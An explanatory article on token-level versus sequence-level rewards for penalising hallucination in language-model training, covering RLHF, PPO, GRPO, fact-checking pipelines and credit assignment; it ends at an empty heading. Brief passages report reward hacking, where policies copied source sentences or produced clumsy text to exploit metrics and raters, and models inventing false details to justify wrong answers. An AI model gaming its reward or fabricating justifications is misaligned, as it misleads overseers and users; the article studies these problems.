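# Token-level and sequence-level rewards for penalising hallucinated or misleading text

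## How rewards are used to train a language model

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Some of this text is false or unsupported by the document the model is working from, which researchers call hallucination. One way to reduce hallucination is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a person or program scores them, with the scores serving as rewards, and an algorithm changes the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A sequence-level reward is one number for a complete response, while a token-level reward is a separate number for each token. The choice matters because errors often involve only a few tokens of an otherwise sound response.

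Suppose a user asks a model who Alan Turing was, and the model answers in 100 tokens. The answer contains six claims, where a claim is a minimal statement that someone can check on its own. Five are true and together cover 30 tokens. The sixth, "Turing was born in 1911", is false, because he was born in 1912. It covers 6 tokens, 2 of them for the year. The remaining 64 tokens link the claims together or contain nothing checkable.

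### Unsupported, false and misleading text

A factual falsehood, such as the wrong birth year, conflicts with the real world. Unsupported content is a separate fault, which can be found only by comparing the output with a source text. If the user had asked for a summary of a short biography that gave no birth year, a summary giving 1912 would be true but unsupported. If the biography had misprinted the year as 1911, a summary repeating it would be supported but false.

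*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper on the InstructGPT models, measured these two faults separately. It used "hallucination" to mean making up information in closed-domain tasks such as summarisation, and it tested statements about the world with a question set named TruthfulQA. The paper acknowledges that the two measures together capture only a small part of what truthfulness means. People now use "hallucination" more loosely, commonly for both faults.

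Misleading text leaves a reader with a false belief, even if every statement in it is true. For example, an answer could correctly say that Turing designed a machine for finding the settings of the German Enigma cipher, but omit that Polish cryptologists had been reading Enigma messages since the early 1930s. Because of that omission, a reader might well conclude that nobody had broken Enigma before Turing.

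### What next-token prediction measures

Before any reinforcement learning, developers train the model to predict text that people have already written. For a training text $w_1, \dots, w_T$ the loss, which training tries to make small, is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The sum has one term for every token. At each position the training procedure looks at the probability the model gave to the token that really came next, and adjusts the parameters to raise it. A text of 100 tokens therefore supplies 100 separate corrections, each tied to a known position.

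The loss measures how closely the model's predictions match the training text. If a web page wrongly gives Turing's birth year as 1911, the loss on that page falls as the model puts more probability on 1911. True statements often outnumber false ones in the training data, which helps explain why models trained this way get many facts right, but no term in the sum depends on whether the text is true. The loss also gives factual errors no more weight than stylistic ones. The two tokens of the year contribute two terms out of 100, just as two tokens of filler would.

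Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) described two further gaps between this training and how people use the model in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. During training the model always continues text written by someone else, but in use it continues its own words, so one mistake can lead to more. They named this problem exposure bias. The second gap is that the loss scores one word at a time, while users and researchers judge the whole output.

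### Generation as a decision process

Reinforcement learning applies to problems in which an agent moves through states, takes actions and receives rewards. Xiao and Zhu (2026) explain in *Foundations of Large Language Models* that text generation fits this description directly. Here, $x$ is the prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ is the response.

- The state at step $t$ is the prompt plus the text so far, $s_t = (x, y_{<t})$.
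- The action is the next token, $y_t$.
- The policy is the language model itself, seen as a probability distribution over the next token, $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$.
- An episode is one complete response. A response that the policy samples during training is a rollout.

Only the choice of token is random in this process, since the next state is always the old state with the new token added. The Turing answer is an episode of 100 actions. When the model reaches the birth year, its state is the user's question plus every token of the answer up to "born in".

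Ranzato and colleagues calculate the number of possible episodes as the vocabulary size raised to the power of the length. For a vocabulary of 10,000 words and a sentence of 30 words, that is $10^{120}$. Training can sample only a tiny fraction of these episodes, so its starting point matters a great deal.

### Sequence-level and token-level rewards

A sequence-level reward is a function $R(x, y)$ that takes a prompt and a complete response and returns one number. A token-level reward is a function $r_t = r(s_t, y_t)$ that returns a number at every step. In both cases training looks for the policy with the highest expected total,

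$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right].$$

Any sequence-level reward fits this formula if $r_t = 0$ for every $t < T$ and $r_T = R(x, y)$. If a scorer gives −1 to any answer that contains a false claim, the Turing answer receives 99 zeros and then −1 at token 100. A token-level scorer might instead give −1 to each of the two tokens in the year and 0 to the other 98. The first reward is sparse and delayed, which makes it hard to tell which of the 100 token choices to change. A dense reward has informative values at many steps.

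Most of the methods for reducing hallucination start from reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In its usual form, people compare several responses to the same prompt, developers train a second network (the reward model) to predict those preferences, and the reward model then supplies $R(x, y)$ for new responses. RLHF adds a penalty for moving away from the model that training started with. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a comparison of methods for learning from preferences, gives the resulting reward for each token:

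$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t < T \\ R(x, y) & \text{if } t = T. \end{cases}$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy gives a token probability 0.5 and the reference model gives it 0.25, the logarithm of their ratio is about 0.69. With the paper's default $\beta$ of 0.05, the penalty lowers the token's reward by about 0.035. A token that the policy makes less likely than the reference model gets a small bonus. The penalty is called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty because the logarithm's average over the policy's own samples is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This divergence is never negative, so the penalty is never negative on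 average.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the same penalty to the whole response. They divided the policy's probability for the response by the reference model's, took the logarithm, multiplied it by $\beta$ and subtracted the result from the reward model's score. The two forms agree because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. They used the penalty to keep the policy's output varied and to keep responses within the range where the reward model's scores are still valid. In their experiments on style, it also kept the text coherent, although the human raters were not scoring coherence.

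Every token in standard RLHF receives a reward, but for all tokens except the last, that reward measures only how far the model has moved from the starting model. A false year among those tokens therefore receives no penalty if the starting model already favoured it.

### PPO and GRPO

A training algorithm has to turn these rewards into changes to the model. Policy gradient methods do so by sampling rollouts and then raising or lowering the probability of each sampled token in proportion to its advantage, which is how much better things went than expected:

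$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t \, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right].$$

A positive advantage $A_t$ makes the token more likely in that context, and a negative one makes it less likely. Because the reward is used only as a multiplier in the update, it can come from a source that has no gradient, such as a human rater, a search engine or a fact-checking program.

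PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which dates from 2017, obtains the advantage with the help of a value function $V(x, y_{<t})$, a second network that estimates the final reward from the text written so far. In the version in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, the advantage is $A_t = G_t - V(x, y_{<t})$, where $G_t$ is the sum of the rewards from step $t$ to the end, and training fits $V$ to the observed $G_t$ by least squares. (Working implementations use a smoothed variant, generalised advantage estimation.) If the value function predicts 0.7 just before the birth year and the rewards from there on add up to 0.2, the next token has an advantage of −0.5. PPO then limits how far one round of updates can move the policy. It compares each token's new probability with its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the version of the policy that produced the rollouts. With $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,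 y_{<t}) / \pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, the quantity to maximise, which *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) writes with a minus sign as a loss, is the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big).$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a common setting, raising a good token's probability by more than a fifth does not increase the objective any further, and neither does lowering a bad token's probability by more than a fifth. Xiao and Zhu use a single symbol for $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, but the algorithm replaces $\pi_{\text{old}}$ every time it collects new rollouts, while $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ usually stays fixed throughout training.

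GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) does without the value function. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek proposed it in 2024 for training models on mathematics. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ rollouts, which receive the rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, and the advantage of rollout $i$ is its standard score within the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

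In the basic form with a sequence-level reward, every token of rollout $i$ receives the same advantage $A_i$, and the update uses the clipped ratio from PPO. Suppose the reward is 1 for an answer with no false claims and 0 otherwise. If three of four answers to the question about Turing get 1 and the one with the wrong birth year gets 0, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The first three answers each have an advantage of about 0.58, and the fourth has −1.73. The GRPO objective can also include a KL penalty.

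### From overlap scores to human feedback

The first rewards for whole texts came from metrics that researchers already used to evaluate translations and summaries. BLEU and ROUGE count how many short word sequences an output shares with a human-written reference text. Ranzato and colleagues used them as sequence-level rewards, which the model received only at the end of each sentence. Training from a random policy did not converge in a reasonable time, so their algorithm, MIXER, began with ordinary next-word training. It then applied reinforcement learning to the last two or three words of each sentence and extended it backwards in stages to cover the whole sentence. Compared with next-word training alone, MIXER raised the ROUGE score for writing news headlines from 13.01 to 16.22 and the BLEU score for German-to-English translation from 17.74 to 20.73.

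The gains were specific to the metric used as the reward. On headlines, a model trained for ROUGE scored 5.80 on BLEU, compared with 8.16 for plain next-word training and 9.32 for a model trained for BLEU. Word overlap is also a poor measure of truth. In one of the paper's samples, the source sentence reports a warning that Greece risks bankruptcy if it fails to take radical extra measures. MIXER's headline begins "greece does not take radical measures", which states the condition as a fact.

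Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, traces the path from there to RLHF. Policies trained on overlap scores learned to produce clumsy text that scored well. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a policy raises the measured reward without the improvement that the reward was meant to measure. Researchers responded by mixing in next-word training, and later by adopting metrics that compare meaning instead of wording. In a separate line of work, which began with games and simulated robots, researchers learned the reward from human judgements. Gehrmann complains that papers in the two lines rarely cite each other, although reward models and evaluation metrics both score the quality of a text.

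Ziegler and colleagues were among the first to apply the second line of work to a pretrained language model. Their raters picked the best of four responses, because early trials had shown that people struggle to give consistent absolute scores. For continuing a text in a given style, 5,000 of these comparisons were enough for raters to prefer the trained model to the untrained one 86% of the time. The summarisation models were trained on 60,000 comparisons and learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Raters had been told to penalise inaccuracy, and copying is an easy way to be accurate. Ziegler and colleagues also suggest that some raters may have treated copied sentences as a quick sign of accuracy, and that the models learned to exploit this.

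OpenAI then scaled the method up for InstructGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses per prompt. OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings, then trained the policy using PPO with a per-token KL penalty. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, and the new models made up facts less often in closed-domain tasks. Truthfulness was only one of the criteria behind the reward, and when criteria conflicted, contractors labelling the training data prioritised helpfulness to the user over truthfulness. This order changed only for the final evaluations. With a single preference score like this, a fluent, useful answer can be rated highly even if it contains a wrong year.

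## Why a hallucination is usually judged after the text is complete

Reliably catching the wrong year in the Turing answer requires checking each claim, and researchers have built automatic pipelines to do this. The pipelines normally start from a finished response. This is sometimes necessary because certain faults do not exist until the text ends, but often it is just more convenient or takes less computation.

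### How a claim-checking pipeline works

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for most later pipelines. The study collected biographies of 183 people from InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search-based system PerplexityAI. Annotators broke each biography into short statements containing one piece of information each, and other annotators checked these against Wikipedia. The FActScore of a response is the share of its statements that Wikipedia supports. It averaged 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI. Whole sentences would have been too coarse to score, since 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported statements.

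Human checking cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built automatic versions, in which one language model extracts the statements and another labels them using retrieved Wikipedia passages. For each of the three systems, the best version came within two percentage points of the human average. It was less reliable on individual statements, since errors in opposite directions cancel out only in the average. This matters a good deal if the labels decide which tokens to penalise.

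Later pipelines have more steps, and some steps need more of the text than others. Splitting the response into sentences requires very little text beyond each sentence. Claimify, the extraction method in Metropolitansky and Larson's *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), uses an ordinary sentence splitter and merges any fragment shorter than five characters with the next sentence.

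In *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), a language model then extracts claims from each sentence. A claim describes a single event or state, with whatever details of time and place a reader needs to identify it. The model skips opinions, advice and fiction, so it extracts nothing from "Turing was a genius". It receives each sentence with up to three sentences before it and up to one after it, so extraction has to wait for the next sentence.

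The pipeline must also identify what pronouns and other references stand for. "It was released in 2010", an example from *WildClaims* (2025), cannot be checked until the reader knows that "it" is the first iPad. FActScore omitted this step and produced statements such as "His notable film credits include The Game." The missing name usually comes earlier in the text, but SAFE, a 2024 pipeline, uses the entire response to resolve references. Claimify uses a configurable number of sentences on either side of a sentence, and discards the sentence if it is still ambiguous.

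Once it is clear what a claim says, a checker can find evidence and label the claim without any later text. VeriScore sends the claim to Google as a query, collects up to ten results and labels the claim supported only if the results support every part of it. "Unsupported" therefore covers both claims that the results contradict and claims that they don't settle. When Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results, the results supported 55% of the claims and contradicted fewer than 3%. The results did not settle the other 42%, often because they did not mention some part of the claim.

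More recently, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, trained one model to carry out all these steps. EAVer receives the question and the complete response, and groups claims about the same person or thing. If it is confident about every claim in a group, it labels them directly. Otherwise it searches and keeps a short summary of the evidence for the whole group. It needed about 3 searches per response, compared with between 16 and 107 for the other pipelines tested. Having the complete text reduces the number of searches because claims that share evidence can be checked together, but it does not make the labels reliable. On a test set with human labels, the best version of EAVer labelled 36% of the unsupported claims as supported.

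The last step, aggregation, does need the whole list of claims. VeriScore combines precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports, with a measure of how much the response contains. If $S$ of the $|C|$ claims are supported, then

$$P = \frac{S}{|C|}, \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right), \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $K$ is the median number of claims in responses to similar prompts, and $F_1$ is 0 if $S$ is 0. The Turing answer has five supported claims out of six, so its precision is 0.83. If $K$ is 8, $R$ is 0.63 and the final score is 0.71. One more sentence could change all three numbers. Some pipelines also remove repeated claims at this stage or earlier, as *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) does to stop repetition from inflating the score.

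### Errors that are visible at the token

A verifier with a reliable biography could reject the false claim "Turing was born in 1911" as soon as the year appears, because everything a reader needs to interpret the year comes before it.

Errors in a single word or phrase seem to be common. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported statements, and in a third of them a single Wikipedia sentence contradicted a specific word or phrase, such as a number, date or name. One biography called the baseball player Eric Hacker the International League's Pitcher of the Year, when he had been Pitcher of the Week, so the statement became false only at its last word. The sample is small, though, and biographies contain unusually many dates and titles.

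Claim-checking pipelines cannot judge hallucinations immediately because they extract claims from finished sentences. Other tools, such as detectors that read a model's internal activations, can score each token as the model generates it.

### Errors that later words can remove

Suppose the answer reads "Turing was born in 1911, according to one misprinted biography." The text up to the year is the same as before, but the sentence now attributes the date to a source and may well be true. A hedge ("or perhaps 1912") would weaken the claim, and a negation can reverse it, as in "The idea that Turing was born in 1911 is wrong." The model might also correct itself in the next sentence. In all these cases, a penalty given at the year would come too early. Judging the plain version at the year assumes that nothing afterwards will withdraw the claim, which is a fairly safe assumption in a short biography.

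Metropolitansky and Larson give an example in which the rest of the sentence changes what a word means: "Miller has been described as the architect of Trump's controversial immigration policies." A pipeline that shortened this to "Miller has been described as an architect" might find a page about a building architect named John Miller and label the claim supported. The label would be right for the wrong reason, because the sentence is about the political adviser Stephen Miller.

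Missing context can also reverse a label. Metropolitansky and Larson give another example, a sentence saying that John Smith supported government regulations in a podcast on electric vehicles. If the extracted claim is only that he "supports government regulations", a search may find that he opposes regulating healthcare or AI, and the pipeline may then label the claim false. They therefore propose checking the claim once as extracted and once with as much context as possible. If both checks give the same verdict, the missing context did not affect it.

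*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) splits a complicated sentence into pairs of linked entities and searches for evidence on each pair. The verifier also receives the full sentence, including any negation, hedge or attribution, so it doesn't check fragments on their own. If the evidence refutes one pair, the whole sentence counts as refuted.

A full sentence is enough to judge most of these examples, and a correction may need only one or two more. How far ahead a pipeline should look is partly a choice. VeriScore's window includes only one following sentence, so a correction two sentences after the wrong year would not affect the original claim. The response would be counted as having one unsupported claim and one supported claim, even though a reader would finish it knowing the right year.

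### Faults of the whole text

An omission can be judged only at the end, because a later sentence might supply what is missing. Min and colleagues describe a biography of Mary I of England that covers her exclusion from the succession and the humiliation of being declared illegitimate, but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. A biography like this can score perfectly on FActScore, which measures only the statements that are present. Penalising unsupported statements can also make omissions worse. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small model only for answers without unsupported sentences. The share of such answers rose from 0.21 to 0.41, but the score for covering the expected content fell from 0.46 to 0.33.

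A contradiction becomes visible earlier, when the second of two incompatible claims appears. A pipeline that checks each claim separately can miss it, as Chiang and Lee (2024) showed in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* using people who share a name. They collected 500 ambiguous names from Wikipedia, gave language models five retrieved passages for each name and asked for a biography. Llama-2-13b-chat wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth date belongs to a swimmer and the death date to a man known for American football. Wikipedia supports both statements, so the paragraph's FActScore is 100%, even though the person it describes never existed.

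Chiang and Lee's alternative, D-FActScore, first groups the statements that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best matches each group and checks the whole group against that page alone. Human annotators applied both scores to 100 biographies from each of three models:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 |
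| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9 | 83.2 |

Llama scores higher than Tulu on the original metric but lower on the new one, because it was good at copying sentences from the passages but worse at telling people apart. These are old models and the names were chosen to be difficult, so the gaps don't show how often current systems make this mistake. The best-matching page depends on all the statements in the group. If most of the biography fits the swimmer, the death date is the error, but if most of it fits the other man, the birth date is. Later sentences can therefore change which earlier tokens count as errors.

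True statements can also mislead because of their order. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives the example of a story in which Mike is violent towards Amy, the couple separate, and Amy later goes out with John. If a retelling puts the outing first, it seems to have provoked the violence, and Amy appears to be at fault. Each event on its own still matches the original story.

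The MontageLie benchmark contains 1,303 source texts with summaries, drawn from television transcripts and books. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, divided each correct summary into events in chronological order. The researchers shuffled the events and had the model write a new summary one event at a time, telling it to treat each event as happening after the text so far. They set the difficulty by the share of event pairs whose order the shuffle reversed, from 80–90% at the easiest level to 5–15% at the hardest. Five events make ten pairs, so the hardest level for a five-event summary swaps two neighbouring events. When people checked 200 misleading summaries, at least 96% at every level had changed the meaning of the original, and at least 98% had kept its events intact.

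Zheng and colleagues then tested whether automatic evaluators scored correct summaries higher than misleading ones. Their measure, AUC-ROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct summary outscores a randomly chosen misleading one, so guessing gives 50%. FActScore, using GPT-4o mini, reached 50.45%. The same model reached 64.23% when it judged the whole summary at once, the best average among existing methods. Their own method, DoveScore, checks each event and then compares the order of events in the summary with their order in the source. It averaged 65.25%, about one point better than judging the whole summary at once, but did slightly worse than that approach at the hardest level.

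FActScore's result is close to inevitable, because it discards the order of the statements before checking them. The result for the complete summary is more informative, since a judge with all the necessary text still failed often. However, the evaluators were fairly small models by current standards, and stronger ones may do better. It is also debatable whether the summaries consist only of true statements, since a summary that places the outing before the violence makes a false claim about their order. On this view, the pipelines fail because they extract too few kinds of claim. A better extractor could catch the error as soon as the second event appears, although there would be no error if later text revealed that event to be a flashback.

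### Early errors that cause later ones

A verifier may find a false statement caused by an error much earlier in the response. If the Turing answer gives his birth year as 1911 and later adds that he died in June 1954 "aged 42", the age is wrong (he was 41), but it follows from the wrong birth year. When the model comes to state his age, it has to contradict the earlier year, correct it or make a second error.

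Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, studied this effect in ChatGPT and GPT-4. They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, on whether a number is prime, whether a US senator from a given state had attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. These questions take several steps of reasoning, yet both models gave "Yes" or "No" as their first token more than 95% of the time. ChatGPT answered 39.9% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 only 16.6%. They then justified their wrong answers with false details. GPT-4, for example, said that 9,677 was not prime because it equals 13 × 745. (That product is 9,685.)

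Zhang and colleagues extracted the false details and asked the same model about them in a new conversation. ChatGPT identified 67% of its own false claims as wrong, and GPT-4 identified 87%. GPT-4 rejected 13 as a factor of 9,677 when asked separately, so a lack of knowledge does not explain why it wrote the multiplication. They argue that models make such errors because they learn to continue a text consistently. Once "No" is in the response, a made-up factor fits better than a statement that the number is prime.

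Asking the models to think step by step before answering reduced errors considerably. Both then answered every senator question correctly, and they got at most 10% of the prime number questions and 30% of the flight questions wrong. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers still contained a false claim that it could recognise as false when asked separately, often because an early reasoning step had gone wrong. The models are from 2023, and Zhang and colleagues chose questions that invite a premature answer, so ordinary prompts to current models should not produce rates like these.

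Evidence from longer texts is consistent with snowballing but less direct. Min and colleagues found that statements later in a biography were less accurate than earlier ones for all three systems. They suggest two possible reasons. Errors may build on each other, and biographies tend to begin with facts such as nationality and profession, which appear more often in training data. Their comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

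### When a judgement is possible, and which tokens it concerns

Researchers often justify sequence-level rewards by saying that only a complete response can be judged. This is strictly true of omissions, and of any score that depends on the full list of claims. For most other faults, a judgement is possible earlier:

| Fault | Earliest point for a judgement | Tokens concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong year | At the year, if nothing later withdraws it | The year |
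| Claim that later words may change | End of the sentence, or a correction soon after | The claim and any words that qualify it |
| Contradiction or mixed identities | At the second claim, though the blame may stay open | One or both claims |
| Misleading order | When the second event appears, unless later text explains the order | The wording or position of several events |
| Omission | End of the response | None in particular |
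| Snowballed error | At the false detail, or at the earlier mistake | The false detail and the mistake behind it |

The last column matters more than the middle one for training. The algorithm usually updates the model only after the rollouts are complete, so a verifier can read the entire Turing answer, including any later correction, and still penalise only the two tokens of the year. A late judgement therefore does not have to become a single number for the whole response. *BALTO* (2026), for example, describes a training method that converts judgements about factual accuracy into signals for individual tokens.

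Penalising specific tokens does not always work. When a text leaves out Mary's return to the succession, there is no obvious token to penalise. In the prime-number example, the model's opening "No" led to the error. A verifier could correctly mark the later "13 × 745" as false, but penalising only those tokens might just teach the model to invent a different factor.

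## What a single end-of-text reward does to the learning signal

With a sequence-level reward, training uses one number to update every token in a response. Averaged over enough rollouts, these updates still move each token's probability in the right direction. But this can take a very large number of rollouts, and long responses may almost never earn a reward for being free of errors.

### One multiplier for all the tokens

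The expected reward for a prompt is a sum over all possible responses, $J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x, y)$. A given response keeps the same reward however the model changes, so only the probabilities depend on $\theta$. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, the gradient is an average over rollouts:

$$\nabla J = \sum_y R(x,y)\, \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right].$$

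Each term in the inner sum is the direction that makes one token more likely, and $R(x,y)$ multiplies all of them. This is the REINFORCE estimator, the simplest policy gradient method. Most algorithms also subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the average reward for the prompt, so that responses with below-average rewards become less likely. If the Turing answer scores 0 for its wrong year and the baseline is 0.5, the terms for all 100 of its tokens are multiplied by −0.5.

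*Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a granularity mismatch between a single reward for the whole text and a model that generates it token by token. The paper links this mismatch to noisier gradients and a need for more samples.

### Why irrelevant tokens cancel out

A penalty shared by every token in a flawed answer makes the true parts less likely too in a single rollout. On average across rollouts, this effect disappears for tokens that have no influence on the reward.

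To see why, take one position in the text, with state $s_t$, and let $Q(s_t, v)$ be the expected final reward if the next token is $v$. The average update from this position is

$$\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t)\, Q(s_t, v)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t) = \sum_v Q(s_t, v)\, \nabla \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t).$$

If every possible token leads to the same expected reward, $Q$ is a constant and moves outside the sum. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0 and the average update is 0. Where the choice of token matters, the average update reflects only the effect of that choice. The estimator is therefore unbiased, meaning that its average is the true gradient, but the shared multiplier adds noise to each update.

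Suppose a model opens with "Alan Turing" or "Turing" with equal probability, gives the year as 1911 or 1912 with equal probability, and gets everything else right. A response with the correct year, 1912, gets a standardised reward of +1, and one with the wrong year gets −1. If each choice has its own parameter, which sets its log-odds, the gradient term is +0.5 for one option and −0.5 for the other before the reward multiplies it. For the year, the product is 0.5 × 1 or −0.5 × −1, so every rollout moves the parameter by 0.5 towards 1912. For the opening, the product is +0.5 or −0.5 at random. Its average is typically about 0.18 away from zero over 8 rollouts and 0.018 over 800. A real response contains dozens of these irrelevant choices, and they share parameters with the choices that affect the reward.

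*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) writes the same point as a formula. If $a_t$ is token $t$'s own contribution to the advantage, its term in the update is

$$a_t \nabla \log \pi_t + \Big(\sum_{\tau \neq t} a_\tau\Big) \nabla \log \pi_t.$$

The paper calls the second part "aliased credit". If $a_t$ is the change in expected final reward when token $t$ appears, this part averages exactly to zero, but in a long response it can vary far more than the first part. Consistent with this, *VL Norm* (2025) measured 128 responses and found that the squared distance between each response's gradient and the mean gradient grew roughly in proportion to response length.

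### The Turing answer in a group of eight

Suppose GRPO samples eight answers to the Turing question, of which three contain no errors and five, including the 100-token answer with the wrong year, contain at least one. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.484. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the advantages directly for $k$ successes in a group of $G$:

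$$A^{+} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}} = \sqrt{\frac{5}{3}} \approx 1.29, \qquad A^{-} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}} = -\sqrt{\frac{3}{5}} \approx -0.77.$$

(Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which divides by $G-1$ and makes both numbers about 6% smaller.)

All 100 tokens of the flawed answer have an advantage of −0.77, although only the two tokens of the year are wrong. The other 98 include the 30 tokens of the five true claims. A 2% share of wrong tokens is realistic, at least for some tasks. In a pilot study of financial questions answered by Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, *BALTO* found that hallucinated tokens made up an average of 2.77% of a response, with a median of 1.87%.

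The advantages in a group add up to zero (3 × 1.29 equals 5 × 0.77 apart from rounding), so if all eight answers say in the same context that Turing studied at King's College, the updates to that sentence cancel. But if the sentence happens to appear in one clean answer and four flawed ones, its total advantage is 1.29 − 4 × 0.77, or about −1.8, and the model becomes less likely to write a true statement. In another group, the imbalance could make the same sentence more likely.

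More rollouts would remove this noise, but not a separate incentive to leave claims out. Including a claim that the model gets right nine times out of ten lowers the chance of an error-free answer, so the tokens that introduce it receive a negative update on average. The gradient is correct here, but the reward is flawed because it gives no credit for including the claim. *BALTO* warns that penalties on supported text can make a model's answers shorter and more cautious, but only part of that effect is a failure of credit assignment.

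### What finite groups, clipping and length normalisation change

With the plain estimator, the contributions of irrelevant tokens average to exactly zero, but training algorithms modify the estimator. Some of the changes are harmless. GRPO includes each rollout's own reward in the group mean it uses as a baseline. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) shows that, without division by the standard deviation, this multiplies the expected gradient by $(G-1)/G$ for a group of $G$ rollouts, so with eight rollouts the gradient is an eighth smaller and keeps its direction. Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts, but the contributions of irrelevant tokens still average to zero because the advantages depend only on the rewards.

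Clipping can introduce bias, but only once an algorithm reuses the same rollouts for further updates. On the first update after sampling, the old and new probabilities are still equal, so clipping has no effect (*Probe with Participation Trophies*, 2026). *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) shows that if the KL divergence between the old and new policies is $D$ at some position, the probability that the ratio $\rho_t$ reaches or leaves the limits $1 \pm \epsilon$ is at most $\sqrt{2D}/\epsilon$. With $D = 0.0002$ and $\epsilon = 0.2$, the bound is 10%. Even when terms are clipped, they do not necessarily bias the total.

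PPO also ignores the change in the probability of the text before a token, because its ratio corrects only for the change in the token's own probability. *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees* (2026) measured the cosine between PPO's gradient and the exact one, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The cosine fell from 1.000 to 0.951 in one test as the new policy moved away from the old one, and to 0.20 in another at a KL divergence of about 0.33. The problem mostly goes away with small steps, and *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that clipping then leaves the main trend of training unchanged.

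No token can affect a random reward, so the updates cancel out on average for every token. Yet some researchers have reported that random rewards improved Qwen's mathematics models on a standard test. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), one explanation is bias from clipping, and another is that the models had already seen the test problems. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) point instead to the training prompts. They report that random rewards can help when the prompts cover a narrow domain in which the model is already strong, but make the model worse when the prompts are broad. The cause is still disputed, but an average update of zero does not guarantee that a training run will leave the model unchanged.

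Length normalisation can also disrupt the cancellation. The original GRPO objective divides each response's sum by its number of tokens (*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, 2026). Each token in a flawed 200-token answer therefore receives half the penalty of a token in a flawed 100-token answer. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), this favours longer answers among the flawed ones and shorter answers among the correct ones, but the net effect in GRPO is fairly small because the two tendencies roughly balance.

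If a phrase adds length without affecting the reward, the updates it receives from correct and flawed answers cancel out exactly, provided those answers are otherwise equally long. However, *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* found that a small Qwen model trained with GRPO gave longer responses when it was wrong. In that situation, harmless filler can receive a nonzero update on average. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, divides the loss by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token has the same weight.

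### Error-free answers become rarer with length

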